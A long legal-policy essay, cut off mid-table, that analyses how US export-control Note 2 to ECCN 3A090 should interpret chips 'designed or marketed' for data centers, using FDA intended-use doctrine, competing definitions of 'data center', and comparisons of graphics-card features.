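The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many products as drugs or medical devices because of the use their sellers intend. Under its regulation on intended uses, which it revised in the Federal Register (2021), a product's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labeling and their representatives. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, conversations, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. The matching text for medical devices, the eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses*, was still in force in July 2026.

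Some companies and trade groups wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The FDA refused, because sellers could then escape regulation by omitting the claims or printing false ones. In *United States v. Carlson* (2016), a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts labeled "not for human consumption." The trial judge told the jury to decide what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and the jury convicted. In *United States v. Travia* (2001), the defendants were accused of selling unlabeled balloons of nitrous oxide in the parking lot of a rock concert. The court thought the lack of labels might strengthen the government's case, since buyers and sellers didn't need them to understand each other.

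The disadvantage is uncertainty. The law firm Sidley objected in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) that the FDA had replaced a standard based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless" one. In the rule's preamble, the FDA had already rejected the charge that its regulations were too vague, partly because manufacturers had shown little difficulty with them in nearly seventy years.

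BIS could not simply copy the FDA's approach, because the wording is different. To defend its broad view of the evidence, the FDA quoted four dissenting Supreme Court justices, who noted that Congress wrote "intended" in the statute, not "claimed." BIS wrote "marketed," which is closer to "claimed." A chip maker may know that customers put its gaming cards in servers, and even welcome it, without marketing the cards for that purpose.

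The FDA also observed that a seller's claims matter more for some products than for others. A federal court treated honey as a drug because its seller advertised it as a cure for various diseases. Nothing about the honey itself would have shown that purpose, whereas a synthetic drug's effects can reveal its purpose without any advertising. A fast graphics chip is more like the honey, because it works in both gaming computers and servers, and its speed alone doesn't show which use the seller intends.

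### Whose marketing counts

"Marketed" could refer only to the chip maker's marketing. This reading fits the heading of 3A090, which covers integrated circuits, and it is easy to check. But the chip maker could then leave all data-center advertising to the companies that build cards that use its chips. If anyone's marketing counted, a single reseller's website could bring a gaming chip under 3A090 for every exporter, including the chip maker.

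The FDA's rules suggest a middle course. They make manufacturers, packers and distributors each responsible for their own purposes and those of their representatives. A distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labeling for the new use. The FDA does not automatically attribute the distributor's purpose to the manufacturer, but it can count that purpose as evidence if the manufacturer knew that others were offering the product for that use.

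Applied to Note 2, this would make each exporter responsible for its own marketing and for any marketing it authorized or knowingly supported. The same chip could then fall under 3A090 when a server builder exports it but not when the chip maker does. That is awkward, because the control list classifies goods regardless of who sells them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does accept results that depend on the exporter when it administers NAC. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explain that approval of a NAC notification covers only the exporter who filed it, so several companies may have to file for the same product. But NAC is an exception, and the chip's classification is the same for every company that files.

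The FAQs also allow for exporters who neither designed nor made the chip. These exporters will usually submit the manufacturer's data sheet, so BIS seems to expect the manufacturer's statements to be the normal evidence, although the FAQs don't exclude a reseller's own advertisements.

A server builder sells the chip as part of a machine, so an advertisement for its rack servers also markets the chip for data centers. A cloud company usually keeps the chip and sells computing time, so its advertisements show that it uses the chip in a data center but do not offer the chip itself. If the chip maker promotes the cloud service to show buyers what the chip can do, that promotion is the chip maker's own marketing.

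Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090 blower GPU sells for $5,999 at U.S. retailer* describes a real example, AFOX's GeForce RTX 5090 32GB Professional. The card combines Nvidia's flagship gaming chip with a blower, a cooler that pushes hot air out of the case so that several cards can sit side by side. A workstation motherboard can hold up to four. AFOX does not appear to be an official Nvidia partner, and TweakTown's *Want a blower-style NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPU from a US retailer?* suggests that the chips and memory may come from other RTX 5090 cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPUs with blower-style coolers appear in China* describes similar cards for AI work in China, where factories have moved RTX 5090 chips into blower cards for AI servers.

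The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so the data-center test affects only whether an exporter can use NAC. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page promotes games, creative software and "Max AI performance," all of which a buyer can use on a desktop. If a factory buys gaming cards, removes the chips and advertises the rebuilt cards for AI servers, the factory has marketed them for data centers and should not be able to reexport them under NAC. It would make little sense to treat Nvidia's ordinary gaming cards as marketed for data centers too, since Nvidia had no part in the factory's advertising. AFOX's card is harder to judge, because a four-card workstation is not obviously a data-center product.

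The result changes if the card company is an official partner. Suppose the maker of the 2,500-TPP chip supplies a partner, approves its server-style cooler and lets the partner advertise the card "for AI servers." The partner has marketed the card for data centers, so Note 2 should not exclude the card's chip from 3A090. The chip maker has knowingly supported that marketing, so the chips it ships for that card should also be in 3A090. Chips it ships to other partners for ordinary gaming cards need not be in 3A090.

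A reseller in another country might advertise servers with eight of these gaming cards each. If the chip maker has no connection with the reseller, the advertisement should affect only the reseller's shipments. Once the chip maker lists the reseller as a partner, pays for part of its advertising or fills orders for those servers, it has adopted the reseller's marketing as its own. This matters more if the reseller's parent company is Chinese, because exporters need a license to send advanced computing items to such a company even if it is located outside China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The requirement applies only to chips on the list, so the chip maker's need for a license to supply the reseller could depend on whether the advertisement counts.

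### Which statements count

The data sheet is the safest place to start because it is the only document BIS mentions by name in its NAC instructions. A product page serves the same purpose for buyers. A keynote is also marketing if an executive presents a rack of gaming cards in it as something to buy. If the same executive tells investors that some customers run gaming cards in servers, that is weaker evidence because the remark is not addressed to buyers.

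Marketing can be private. In a case about a medical device company, *United States v. Vascular Solutions* (2016), a federal court called it absurd to limit evidence of intent to statements "published to the marketplace." A salesperson who shows a slide deck to one cloud company is trying to sell it the chip, so the deck should also count under Note 2. A product's name can also indicate its intended use. The FDA's example is a device called "CardioCalm," and a graphics card called "Server Edition" would be comparable.

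Sales channels are less direct evidence. The FCC counts retail sale toward its personal-computer test and denies an exemption to medical devices marketed "through retail channels for use by the general public" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). In a case about surgeons' gloves, a court relied partly on the fact that the manufacturer's only customer bought them solely for medical use. A company that offers a graphics card only through server distributors, in orders of a thousand or more, is likewise marketing it for data centers, even if its brochures never mention them. Retail sale doesn't prove that a card isn't marketed for data centers, because server operators can buy from shops too.

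Suppose a drug company's sales staff visit doctors whose patients are outside the group its drug is approved for, but discuss only the approved use. The FDA concluded that such visits do not establish a new intended use by themselves but can support other evidence of one. A chip company that keeps sending its gaming-card sales team to cloud companies would be in a similar position.

Companies also need to be able to talk about uses they do not promote. When a drug company sends doctors safety warnings to reduce the risks of an unapproved use, the FDA does not count those warnings as promotion of that use. By the same reasoning, a chip maker could warn that a gaming card may overheat in a crowded rack without marketing the card for racks.

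Suppose the chip maker's blog praises a customer who has built a cluster of 500 gaming cards. The company not only knows about this use but has chosen to publicize it. If the post describes the savings over server cards, explains how to set up the cluster and links to a sales team, it is an advertisement in the form of a customer story. The post is much weaker evidence of marketing for data centers if it is about a medical discovery and mentions the cards only as the equipment the researchers used.

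### When the marketing counts

Whether a product is "marketed for" data centers could be judged at its launch, on the day of export or later. The FDA's regulation rules out judging drugs and devices only at launch, because their intended uses can change after the manufacturer ships them. For Note 2, the day of export is the natural choice because exporters classify goods then.

Marketing from before the day of export can still matter. A launch video may stay online for years, and a customer may order because of a brochure the company has since withdrawn. On the most sensible reading, earlier claims count for as long as buyers still act on them. Advertising from after the day of export may also help BIS show what salespeople were already telling customers in private.

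The case is harder if a chip maker deletes "data center" from a product page after BIS changes a rule. The maker may have given up that business, in which case it should correct the page, or it may be trying to hide business it wants to keep. The FDA faced this problem when an importer of a psychoactive product removed references to the amount of the active ingredient from its website and blog. The agency treated the pattern of deletions as evidence that the importer was concealing the product's real use.

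BIS would have to look beyond the page in the same way. If the company still trains server builders to install the card and gives cloud companies volume discounts, it is still marketing the card for data centers. If it has stopped doing these things, Note 2 can apply to new orders, provided the chip was not designed for data centers. It is less clear whether Note 2 can apply to orders that customers placed because of the old page. The cautious course is to treat those orders as data-center sales, even if the goods ship after the page is deleted.

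### How much marketing is enough

Note 2 has no word such as "primarily," so it is difficult to argue that only a product's main marketing counts. Such a test would also be easy to evade. A company that spent $10 million advertising a card to data centers could make that a minor part of its campaign by spending $30 million advertising the card to gamers. The FCC avoids this problem by putting a device in the stricter class if home users are among its audiences. If BIS treated data-center buyers the same way, real marketing to them would make the card "marketed for" data centers, however large the gaming campaign was.

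A single mention of data centers should not always be enough. If it were, one careless sentence from a shop assistant could require export licenses for a million gaming cards. The FDA's approach to intended use gives more weight to the kind of evidence than to the quantity. One piece of evidence may be enough in some cases, while others need several pieces together. If a drug or device is already approved for one use, the manufacturer does not intend another use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the product for it. Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) argues that sales and distribution data about such demand are also insufficient on their own.

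A gaming chip has a lawful main market, so the comparison with an approved drug is reasonable. The words "for data center deployment" on an official data sheet should be enough by themselves to show that a chip is marketed for data centers. Heavy buying by server operators should not be enough unless the company sought those buyers. In cases between these, BIS could ask whether the company authorized the statement and aimed it at people who might buy the chip for a data center. A customer story on the company's website would usually meet both conditions, and an engineer's answer on a hobbyist forum would usually meet neither.

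### Whether sellers can choose their own classification

The main objection to a marketing test is that it lets companies decide whether the rule applies to them. For a chip with a TPP below 4,800, the argument is as follows:

1. If nobody designed the chip for data centers, only marketing for data centers can keep it in 3A090.
2. The seller controls its own marketing.
3. The seller can stop marketing the chip for data centers without making it any less useful there.
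4. Data-center operators will find the chip and buy it anyway.
5. The seller can therefore take the chip out of 3A090 and still supply data centers.

One reply is that the fourth premise is too strong, because a company loses sales by staying silent about data centers. Large operators want tested servers, warranties and technical support, and a company can hardly provide these while claiming not to sell to data centers. This reply is persuasive when the buyer is a bank that can buy an ordinary server card instead, but much less so when it is a Chinese AI company that cannot get one. The factories that move gaming chips into server-ready cards are evidence that some buyers will do without the manufacturer's support, and AFOX's price of $5,999 is about three times the RTX 5090's launch price.

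The FCC's system is less exposed to this problem. A company that stops marketing to the public loses most household sales, because families buy what they see in shops and advertisements. Data-center operators employ engineers who read benchmarks, so a chip maker can stop advertising to them and still keep many of them as customers.

Marketing also leaves a record. Customers keep data sheets, websites archive old pages and journalists film keynotes, so a company that advertises to server operators and denies it to BIS runs a real risk of being caught. This limits how far a seller can control its classification under the second premise. But the record is little help against a company that actually stops advertising to server operators, and private sales pitches may never become public.

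The "designed" half of Note 2 provides a stronger answer, because a company that designs a chip for servers cannot free it from the control by not marketing it for data centers. This is already part of the objection's first premise, so the objection applies only to chips that nobody designed for data centers. The number of such chips depends on what "designed" means. The broadest version of the intent reading leaves few from companies that also make server products, while the features reading leaves many more, and the objection succeeds for those.

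For chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a NAC notification must also state the customer, the quantity and the expected use. BIS can then require a license on national security grounds, even if it accepts that the chip is a consumer product. Sellers who rely on Note 2 send no notification, so a seller's own account of its marketing may be the only one anyone considers before export.

The present wording may hurt honest companies most. A cautious company might apply for a license because of one old customer story, while a competitor with a similar chip and story decides the story doesn't count and ships without a license. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) warned in its comments on the October 2023 rules that unclear requirements lead companies with similar products to comply differently, which can distort the market. It proposed a mass-market exclusion based on how companies sell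 their chips.

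## What counts as a data center

A company that advertises a graphics card for servers in telephone exchanges has marketed it for data centers only if telephone exchanges count as data centers. Universities, film studios and cryptocurrency miners also run rooms full of computers, which only some people would call data centers.

### The word in the EAR

The EAR did not define "datacenter" in August 2026. Its glossary, Part 772 (*Definitions of Terms*), has no entry for the term, whether spelled as one word or two. BIS defines a term inside an ECCN if only that ECCN uses it, but "datacenter" also appears in § 740.8 and Part 744, so a definition would normally belong in the glossary.

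Exporters should also check whether the November 2026 rule on remote access defines "data center." According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for advanced computing items used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau and other D:5 countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. A definition written for that purpose would not automatically apply to Note 2.

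BIS had used "data center" in a similar way before. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended to data centers an existing program that lets exporters skip license applications for certain goods if BIS has vetted the foreign company receiving them. BIS may ask a data-center operator about its customers and security, and the host government must also give assurances (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The vetting criteria, in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, refer to security standards for "large-scale data center operations." The word "large-scale," which does not appear in Note 2, suggests that a data center can also be small, since the word would otherwise be redundant.

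Both rules concern real sites. BIS can ask an operator how many chips it has and who uses them. Under Note 2, an exporter has to decide whether a chip is meant for a type of place, often from only a design plan or a brochure. A definition that suits building inspections may therefore be a poor way to classify chips.

### The industry's proposal

In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed defining a data center as "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data" through "complex network, compute, and storage infrastructure." The proposal was for the NAC license exception, but Note 2 contains the same phrase, so the definition would presumably apply there too.

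The association wanted to distinguish shared data centers, where several customers train AI models, from "edge" equipment. Edge equipment sits close to the people or machines that use it, for example in a shop or at the foot of a mobile-phone mast. The association linked it with inference, which means running a trained model.

The proposed wording does not quite draw that line, because it mentions neither AI nor training. A cloud company that only runs finished models for millions of users still provides shared access to applications on complex infrastructure, so its site is a data center under the definition. An AI company may also build a site to train only its own models. That site probably meets the definition too, because the company's researchers share applications and data there. But an exporter could cite the association's stated aim to argue that a single-tenant site is different.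 That argument would exclude some of the largest AI training sites.

"Complex" is also hard to apply. A small firm's file server gives its staff shared access to data, but the definition gives no way to tell whether the equipment around it is complex enough to count as a data center.

The word "facility" is hard to apply when the computers occupy only part of a building. The EAR glossary defines "facilities" as buildings or outdoor areas where people use an item built or installed for a particular purpose. If a car factory has one rack of servers, the facility under this definition is the factory. It would be strange to call the whole factory a data center, but the rack is not a building. BIS would have to add that a room, or another separate part of a building, can count as a facility.

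### The "supercomputer" definition

The association also suggested that BIS ask its technical advisory committees about a numerical definition, and offered the EAR's definition of "supercomputer" as a model. A supercomputer is a computing system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. BIS explains that the space corresponds to racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet on 6,400 square feet of floor, which works out to 400 racks. The space can include the gaps between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

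The two performance limits come to the same TPP (100 petaflops is 100,000 trillion operations per second):

$$100{,}000 \times 64 = 200{,}000 \times 32 = 6{,}400{,}000$$

An RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 1,900 of them reach 200 petaflops. Across the 400 available racks, that is only about five cards per rack.

This definition is much easier to check than the association's, because an inspector can count the chips and measure the room. But it would need changes to suit AI, because AI systems mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers, and a chip that handles only those would add nothing to the total, however fast. If BIS replaced the two limits with a combined TPP of 6.4 million, such chips would count, and about 950 RTX 5090s would be enough to meet the definition.

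A harder problem is that computing power is a property of the finished installation. An RTX 4500 Ada is the same product whether its buyer owns ten or ten thousand. BIS wrote the supercomputer definition for provisions that depend on where goods are going or what they will be used to build, so an exporter applying those provisions can at least ask about the installation. But a chip designer usually can't say how many chips each future customer will put in one room.

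### The January 2026 tariff

A US tariff on advanced chips defines a data center in terms of electricity. President Trump imposed the 25 percent duty from 15 January 2026 by a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The duty covers chips, and products containing them, within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. The lower range starts above a TPP of 14,000, far above that of any chip that Note 2 could exclude.

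Several of the exemptions depend on data-center use. Importers do not pay the duty on chips for use in US data centers, in "non-data center" consumer applications such as gaming, workstations and cars, or in "non-data center" industrial applications such as factory robots. Other exemptions cover repairs, research, startups and the public sector. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the chips that remain subject to the duty as those not intended for use in the United States.

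A site counts as a "U.S. data center" only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. That is enough power for 100,000 AI chips if each needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. The definition leaves out many places commonly called data centers, such as a 60-megawatt cloud site. It also seems to leave out a 150-megawatt site that replaces its old chips without drawing more power, because the load is not new. The Federal Register text defines only "U.S. data center," so it is unclear whether "non-data center" uses include everything below the 100-megawatt limit.

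The exemptions depend on where a chip will be used and for what purpose, not on what its maker designed it for. Suppose two identical chips arrive at a US port. One is for a new 150-megawatt AI site in Texas, and the other will go on to a customer abroad. The importer owes the duty only on the chip going abroad. Under a design test, both chips would have the same status, and their maker could determine it before selling either.

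A use test depends on where a chip will be used, but when the chip enters the country, the importer can only state what it expects to happen. The buyer could still move chips from workstations into a server room a year later. The proclamation leaves the Commerce Secretary to decide whether importers need end-use certifications. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, noted that the proclamation also gave no details on how the exemption for building up the US technology supply chain would work.

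The tariff exempts data-center use, so a narrow definition of "data center" limits the exemption. In Note 2, the same definition would instead free more chips from control, because a chip stays controlled if it has a data-center purpose.

### Eight places compared

The table applies these definitions to seven hard cases and, for comparison, to a large AI training site. It also includes the everyday meaning of a room or building used mainly to run servers, with the power and cooling they need. The sizes are invented. Each graphics card performs 100 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 0.1 petaflops, which is slightly less than an RTX 5090.

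| Place | Everyday meaning | Association's definition | Supercomputer limits | Tariff definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University server room with 100 cards | Yes | Yes | No (10 petaflops) | No |
| Factory with one rack of 8 cards that inspect products | No | Probably not | No (0.8 petaflops) | No |
| Telephone exchange with one rack of 8 cards | Unclear | Yes by its wording, no by its aim | No (0.8 petaflops) | No |
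| Film studio's render farm with 500 cards | Yes | Yes | No (50 petaflops) | No |
| Cloud gaming site with 3,000 cards | Yes | Yes | Unclear (300 petaflops) | No |
| Cryptocurrency mine with 5,000 cards | Unclear | No | Unclear (500 petaflops) | No |
| Office with 10 linked workstations, one card each | No | Probably not | No (1 petaflop) | No |
| One company's 80-megawatt AI training site | Yes | Yes by its wording, unclear by its aim | Yes | No |

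The association wanted to leave out edge sites like the telephone exchange. But if the rack there runs applications for thousands of phone customers, it provides shared access over a very complex network. The factory rack is easier to exclude because it serves a few cameras on one production line.

A render farm is a group of computers that turns a film's digital scenes into finished images. Artists send it jobs and share the stored scenes, so it meets the association's definition without doing any AI work. The cloud gaming site runs games on its own cards and streams the pictures to players at home. In its filing guidance for NAC, BIS asks whether an item is for "datacenter or consumer use," but a card designed for this site is for both, because it runs in a data center and serves ordinary gamers.

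The gaming site and the mine both exceed 200 petaflops, and both could fit in the 400-rack space, but it is unclear whether either is a single system. The glossary defines a system as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function," and BIS describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of closely coupled cores. A gaming server runs games for its own players, and a mining card can search for solutions without exchanging much data with other cards. An exporter could therefore argue that each site is a collection of small systems.

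The mine does not give anyone access to applications or data, so it falls outside the association's definition. If its owner adds faster networking and storage and rents the cards out for AI work, the same building with the same chips becomes a data center.

### Who gains from a narrow or a wide reading

A broader reading of "data center" brings more chips under 3A090. Suppose a company designs and advertises a card only for telephone exchanges, and the card has a TPP of 2,500 and a performance density of 8. Under 3A090, the company needs a license to send the card to China only if a telephone exchange counts as a data center.

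For many products, it makes little difference how broadly "data center" is read. Nvidia's L4 is a general server card, so under any of these readings it is intended for data centers, among other places. A gaming card that its maker designs and sells only for home computers falls outside all of them. A narrow reading benefits the companies that make cards for phone networks, factories, render farms and cloud gaming, as well as their customers in China and other restricted countries.

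A narrow reading could also help buyers whom BIS wants to stop. Edge cards have to work with little space and power, so they are often small and efficient, which can give them a high performance density. If Note 2 excluded a chip because its maker designed it for single racks in telephone exchanges, a Chinese AI company could buy thousands and put them in one hall. BIS added the density measure to stop this kind of purchase.

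A minimum size would create another loophole. Few chips have features that suit a 100-megawatt site but not a 60-megawatt one, so disputes would be about how a chip is marketed. A company could print "for sites below 100 megawatts" on its data sheet and sell the same chip as before. BIS could answer that a chip designed for servers of every size is designed for the largest sites too, but then the minimum would achieve very little.

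A wide reading also has drawbacks. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that controls on less powerful products enlarge the market for suppliers in the restricted country and so give them a reason to invest. If US companies cannot sell edge cards to Chinese phone networks and factories, Chinese chip makers face less competition there. The argument is weaker for an edge card that would also be useful in an AI cluster, because blocking those sales may be necessary to keep the card out of one.

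The purpose of the rule does not clearly favor a narrow reading of "data center." The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was concerned about the training of large AI systems, which suggests that the term means large sites. But when BIS explained the controls in October 2023, it named supercomputing as well as AI, so a definition limited to AI work would leave out part of its concern. The term also can't be read too broadly. If ten linked workstations were a data center, ordinary office cards would be "for use in datacenters," and Note 2 would no longer protect many of the products it was written for.

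The everyday meaning of "data center" fits the current text best. It includes university server rooms and render farms, because Note 2 sets no minimum size, but excludes offices and single racks on factory floors. Telephone exchanges are the most important uncertain case, since a phone company can start with one rack and later fill the building with servers. BIS could settle that case by stating whether equipment in a building with another main purpose counts and, if so, from what size.

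## Which product features can serve as evidence

A graphics card's shape, cooler and connectors can be examined whether or not the building that houses it, such as a telephone exchange, counts as a data center. On the features reading of "designed," these details are the main evidence of what the card is for. They also matter on the intent reading, because a company's plans for a product usually affect the product's design. Note 2 lists no data-center features, so exporters have to decide which ones to rely on.

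Four questions help judge whether a feature is good evidence. Does it distinguish known server products from other products? Which products does it wrongly include or miss? How cheaply can a maker or buyer change it? Can an inspector see it?

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is a useful test case because its three versions show what Nvidia changes when it turns a workstation card into a server card. Nvidia's product page lists a Server Edition, a Workstation Edition and a 300-watt Max-Q Workstation Edition, all plug-in cards with 96 gigabytes of memory. The Server Edition performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on dense matrices, for a TPP of about 8,000. The workstation cards also have TPPs well above 4,800, so for all three cards the data-center test affects only whether exporters can use NAC.

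### Form factor and card size

A product's form factor is its shape and the way it attaches to a computer. Most graphics cards plug into a PCI Express slot, which is standard in both desktops and servers. Many of the fastest AI chips come instead as modules that lie flat on a special circuit board, which powers them and connects them to each other. Nvidia's modules are called SXM, and AMD uses an open industry design called OAM. Companies also sell complete racks. A 2026 brochure from the server maker Gigabyte describes one with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in liquid-cooled trays.

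If a product is a module or a rack system, that is close to proof that it is meant for data centers. Ordinary desktops have no socket for a module, and a maker would have to design a new board to sell the same chip as a desktop card. An inspector can easily recognize both forms by sight. But this feature does not identify server products that plug into a slot, such as the L4, and the products it does identify are rarely in doubt. 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists Nvidia's H200 module with a TPP of 15,832, so Note 2 could not exclude it regardless of its purpose.

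Card size is much weaker evidence. All three RTX PRO 6000 cards are two slots wide. The Server Edition and the Max-Q both measure 4.4 by 10.5 inches, and the Workstation Edition is larger, at 5.4 by 12 inches. A size limit would therefore group the Max-Q, a workstation card, with the Server Edition.

Some gaming cards fill three or four slots, which makes them hard to fit in a server and suggests they were designed for desktops. Buyers can get around this with rebuilt cards, such as Chinese RTX 5090s with blower coolers. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites news stories about workshops that upgrade the memory chips of gaming cards.

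### Cooling

A passive card has a heat sink but no fan, so it relies on a server's fans to push air through it. A blower card has a fan that vents hot air outside the case. An open-air card has large fans that release much of the heat inside the case, so it works best in a computer with only one or two cards.

The RTX PRO 6000 comes in all three cooling types. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close*, the Server Edition is passive, the Workstation Edition is open-air, and the Max-Q has blower fans. The computer builder Puget Systems warns on its product page, *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition 96GB*, that the server card depends entirely on the fans in a rack-mounted case. It would overheat in a normal desktop.

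Passive cooling also correctly identifies the L4 as a data center card, and an inspector can see it without turning the card on. But it can misclassify a fanless card made for a dusty factory. A test based only on whether a card has a fan would also misclassify gaming cards that come with a water block for liquid cooling. A better test would be whether the card needs a server's airflow.

Coolers are cheap to change, since a fan costs very little compared with a card that sells for thousands of dollars. If Nvidia added a blower to the Server Edition, the result would look much like the Max-Q, and operators could still put it in a rack. A passive heat sink is therefore good evidence that the maker designed a card for servers, but a fan is only weak evidence that it did not. Blowers in particular suit both servers and workstations with several cards, as AFOX's RTX 5090 card shows.

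### Power connectors and display outputs

The power connector is almost useless as evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, all three RTX PRO 6000 cards have the same 16-pin connector as desktop RTX cards. Some older Nvidia server cards used the kind of plug that powers a computer's main processor, but an adapter costs only a few dollars. The L4 has no power connector because it gets all of its 72 watts from the slot, but many small office cards don't have one either, for the same reason.

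Display outputs are more informative. People normally use a server over a network, so its graphics cards don't need a monitor socket, while a gaming card without one would be hard to sell. The L4 has no display outputs. But the Server Edition's data sheet (NVIDIA, 2025) lists four DisplayPort outputs, as many as the workstation cards have. Puget Systems explains that NVIDIA disables the Server Edition's outputs at the factory because it considers the card a data-center product.

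The relevant fact is whether a card's display outputs work when the customer receives it, so an inspector would have to connect a monitor or check the documentation. An inspector who only counted sockets would misjudge the Server Edition, which ships with its outputs turned off. Manufacturers could also change this feature. Nvidia could easily leave the outputs on, and the maker of a card without any could add them with modest changes to the board. Treating a lack of display outputs as evidence can also catch products whose status is unclear. In 2021, for example, Nvidia sold cryptocurrency-mining cards without display outputs, and a cryptocurrency mine is not obviously a data center.

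### Links between chips

A large AI model is usually too big to train on one chip, so many chips share the work and constantly exchange results. Nvidia's NVLink connects chips directly for this purpose. The 72 chips in Gigabyte's rack have a combined NVLink bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 terabytes per second each. A card in a current PCI Express slot can exchange about 0.13 terabytes per second, roughly a fourteenth as much.

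These links are closely related to the rule's purpose, because BIS is worried about the training of large AI systems. They are also hard for a buyer to add, since much of the circuitry is inside the chip. A maker can leave them out, but its server customers would then get a product that is worse for training.

But the test misses the L4 and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which have no such link. A company can still build a server around cards without one. An NVIDIA data sheet describes machines with up to eight Server Edition cards. The test would also include the GeForce RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with an NVLink connector that let gamers and designers join two cards.

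An inspector can see a connector on the edge of a card but cannot tell by looking whether the link works or how fast it is, though a laboratory can measure the speed.

### Memory type and error correction

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked inside the same package as the processor. It moves data very quickly but costs more than GDDR, the graphics memory that makers solder onto the board around the packaged chip. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and AMD's MI325X has 256 gigabytes.

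High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is strong evidence of a data-center purpose in current products. A buyer cannot realistically add or remove it, and a maker would have to redesign the package to do so. But HBM doesn't help classify the plug-in cards that cause most of the difficulty. The L4 and all three RTX PRO 6000 cards use GDDR memory, as does every current GeForce card.

Memory speed and capacity do not reliably distinguish server products from other products. The Server Edition's memory bandwidth is 1,597 gigabytes per second, while NVIDIA's data sheet for the Max-Q workstation card lists about 1,800. A rule that treated faster memory as a sign of a server product would therefore cover the workstation card before the server card. All three versions have the same memory capacity, and workshops can add memory to gaming cards.

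Error-correcting code (ECC) memory detects and repairs small errors in stored data. This is useful in a server that runs one calculation for weeks, but engineers and film studios also want reliable results. All three RTX PRO 6000 cards have ECC memory, so it distinguishes professional products from most gaming cards but is weak evidence that a card was designed for data centers. Error correction can also depend on software. The driver for the GeForce RTX 4090, an earlier gaming card, let users turn it on, so an inspector would need to run the card to check.

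### Virtualization

Virtualization lets several users or programs share one chip as if each had its own. Nvidia offers it in two main forms. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip's hardware into sections, each with its own memory. vGPU is software that shares a chip among virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one real computer.

The ability to divide a GPU among several users seems to be weak evidence of a server product, because workstation cards can have it too. Cloud companies depend on this kind of sharing, and NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* promotes the Server Edition together with vGPU software. That card can be divided into four sections of 24 gigabytes. But the data sheet for the Max-Q, a workstation card, also lists MIG (Multi-Instance GPU), which divides a card this way, since a small company might want to share one workstation among several designers.

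Virtualization also depends heavily on software, so its absence is weak evidence that a card was not designed for data centers. A maker can disable it before export and restore it with an update, and an inspector looking at the card would see no difference.

### Driver license terms

A driver is the software that lets a computer use its graphics card. NVIDIA's *Driver License Agreement* of February 2025 states that software for GeForce and Titan cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment." Titan was a line of expensive cards for enthusiasts. NVIDIA had added the ban by January 2018, and an older version of the license made an exception for blockchain processing.

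Nvidia's ban on using GeForce software in data centers is evidence of its stated intent. A company that wanted to sell GeForce cards to data centers would be unlikely to forbid them to use the software the cards need. The evidence is more credible because Nvidia introduced the ban years before BIS wrote Note 2 and had a commercial reason to mean it, since its server cards cost much more. But the ban also suggests Nvidia knew some operators wanted to use gaming cards, because a company has little reason to prohibit something nobody wants to do.

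But the agreement is only a contract, and it doesn't stop the driver from working when someone installs the card in a rack. If a user breaks the terms, the license ends automatically and the user must destroy all copies of the software, but Nvidia can enforce this only if it learns of the breach. The agreement says Nvidia collects information about the computer when someone installs the driver on Windows, but it describes no such collection on Linux, which most AI servers use. A data-center operator in China that bought its cards through several resellers may also have little reason to fear a lawsuit in California.

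The license agreement doesn't define "datacenter" either, so a film studio with a render farm faces the same uncertainty under it as an exporter does under Note 2. Because the ban covers only GeForce and Titan, it can't be used to distinguish workstation cards from server cards.

An inspector can read the license in a few minutes, but a maker can rewrite it almost as quickly. If BIS treated a license ban on data center use as proof that a card was not for data centers, every maker of cards whose status was in doubt could add one. A ban would be more convincing if the company gave up sales to enforce it. IAPS recommends that makers void the warranty and refuse support when they suspect that someone has put consumer cards in a data center in a country of concern.

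### Eight products compared

The table lists these features for eight products on sale in 2025 and 2026, based on the makers' specifications. The GeForce entries describe Nvidia's own cards, because other companies sell the same chips with different coolers.

| Product | Form factor | Cooling | Working display outputs | Fast chip-to-chip link | Memory | Hardware partitions | License bans data centers |
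|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5080 (gaming) | Plug-in card | Open-air | Yes | No | 16 GB GDDR | No | Yes |
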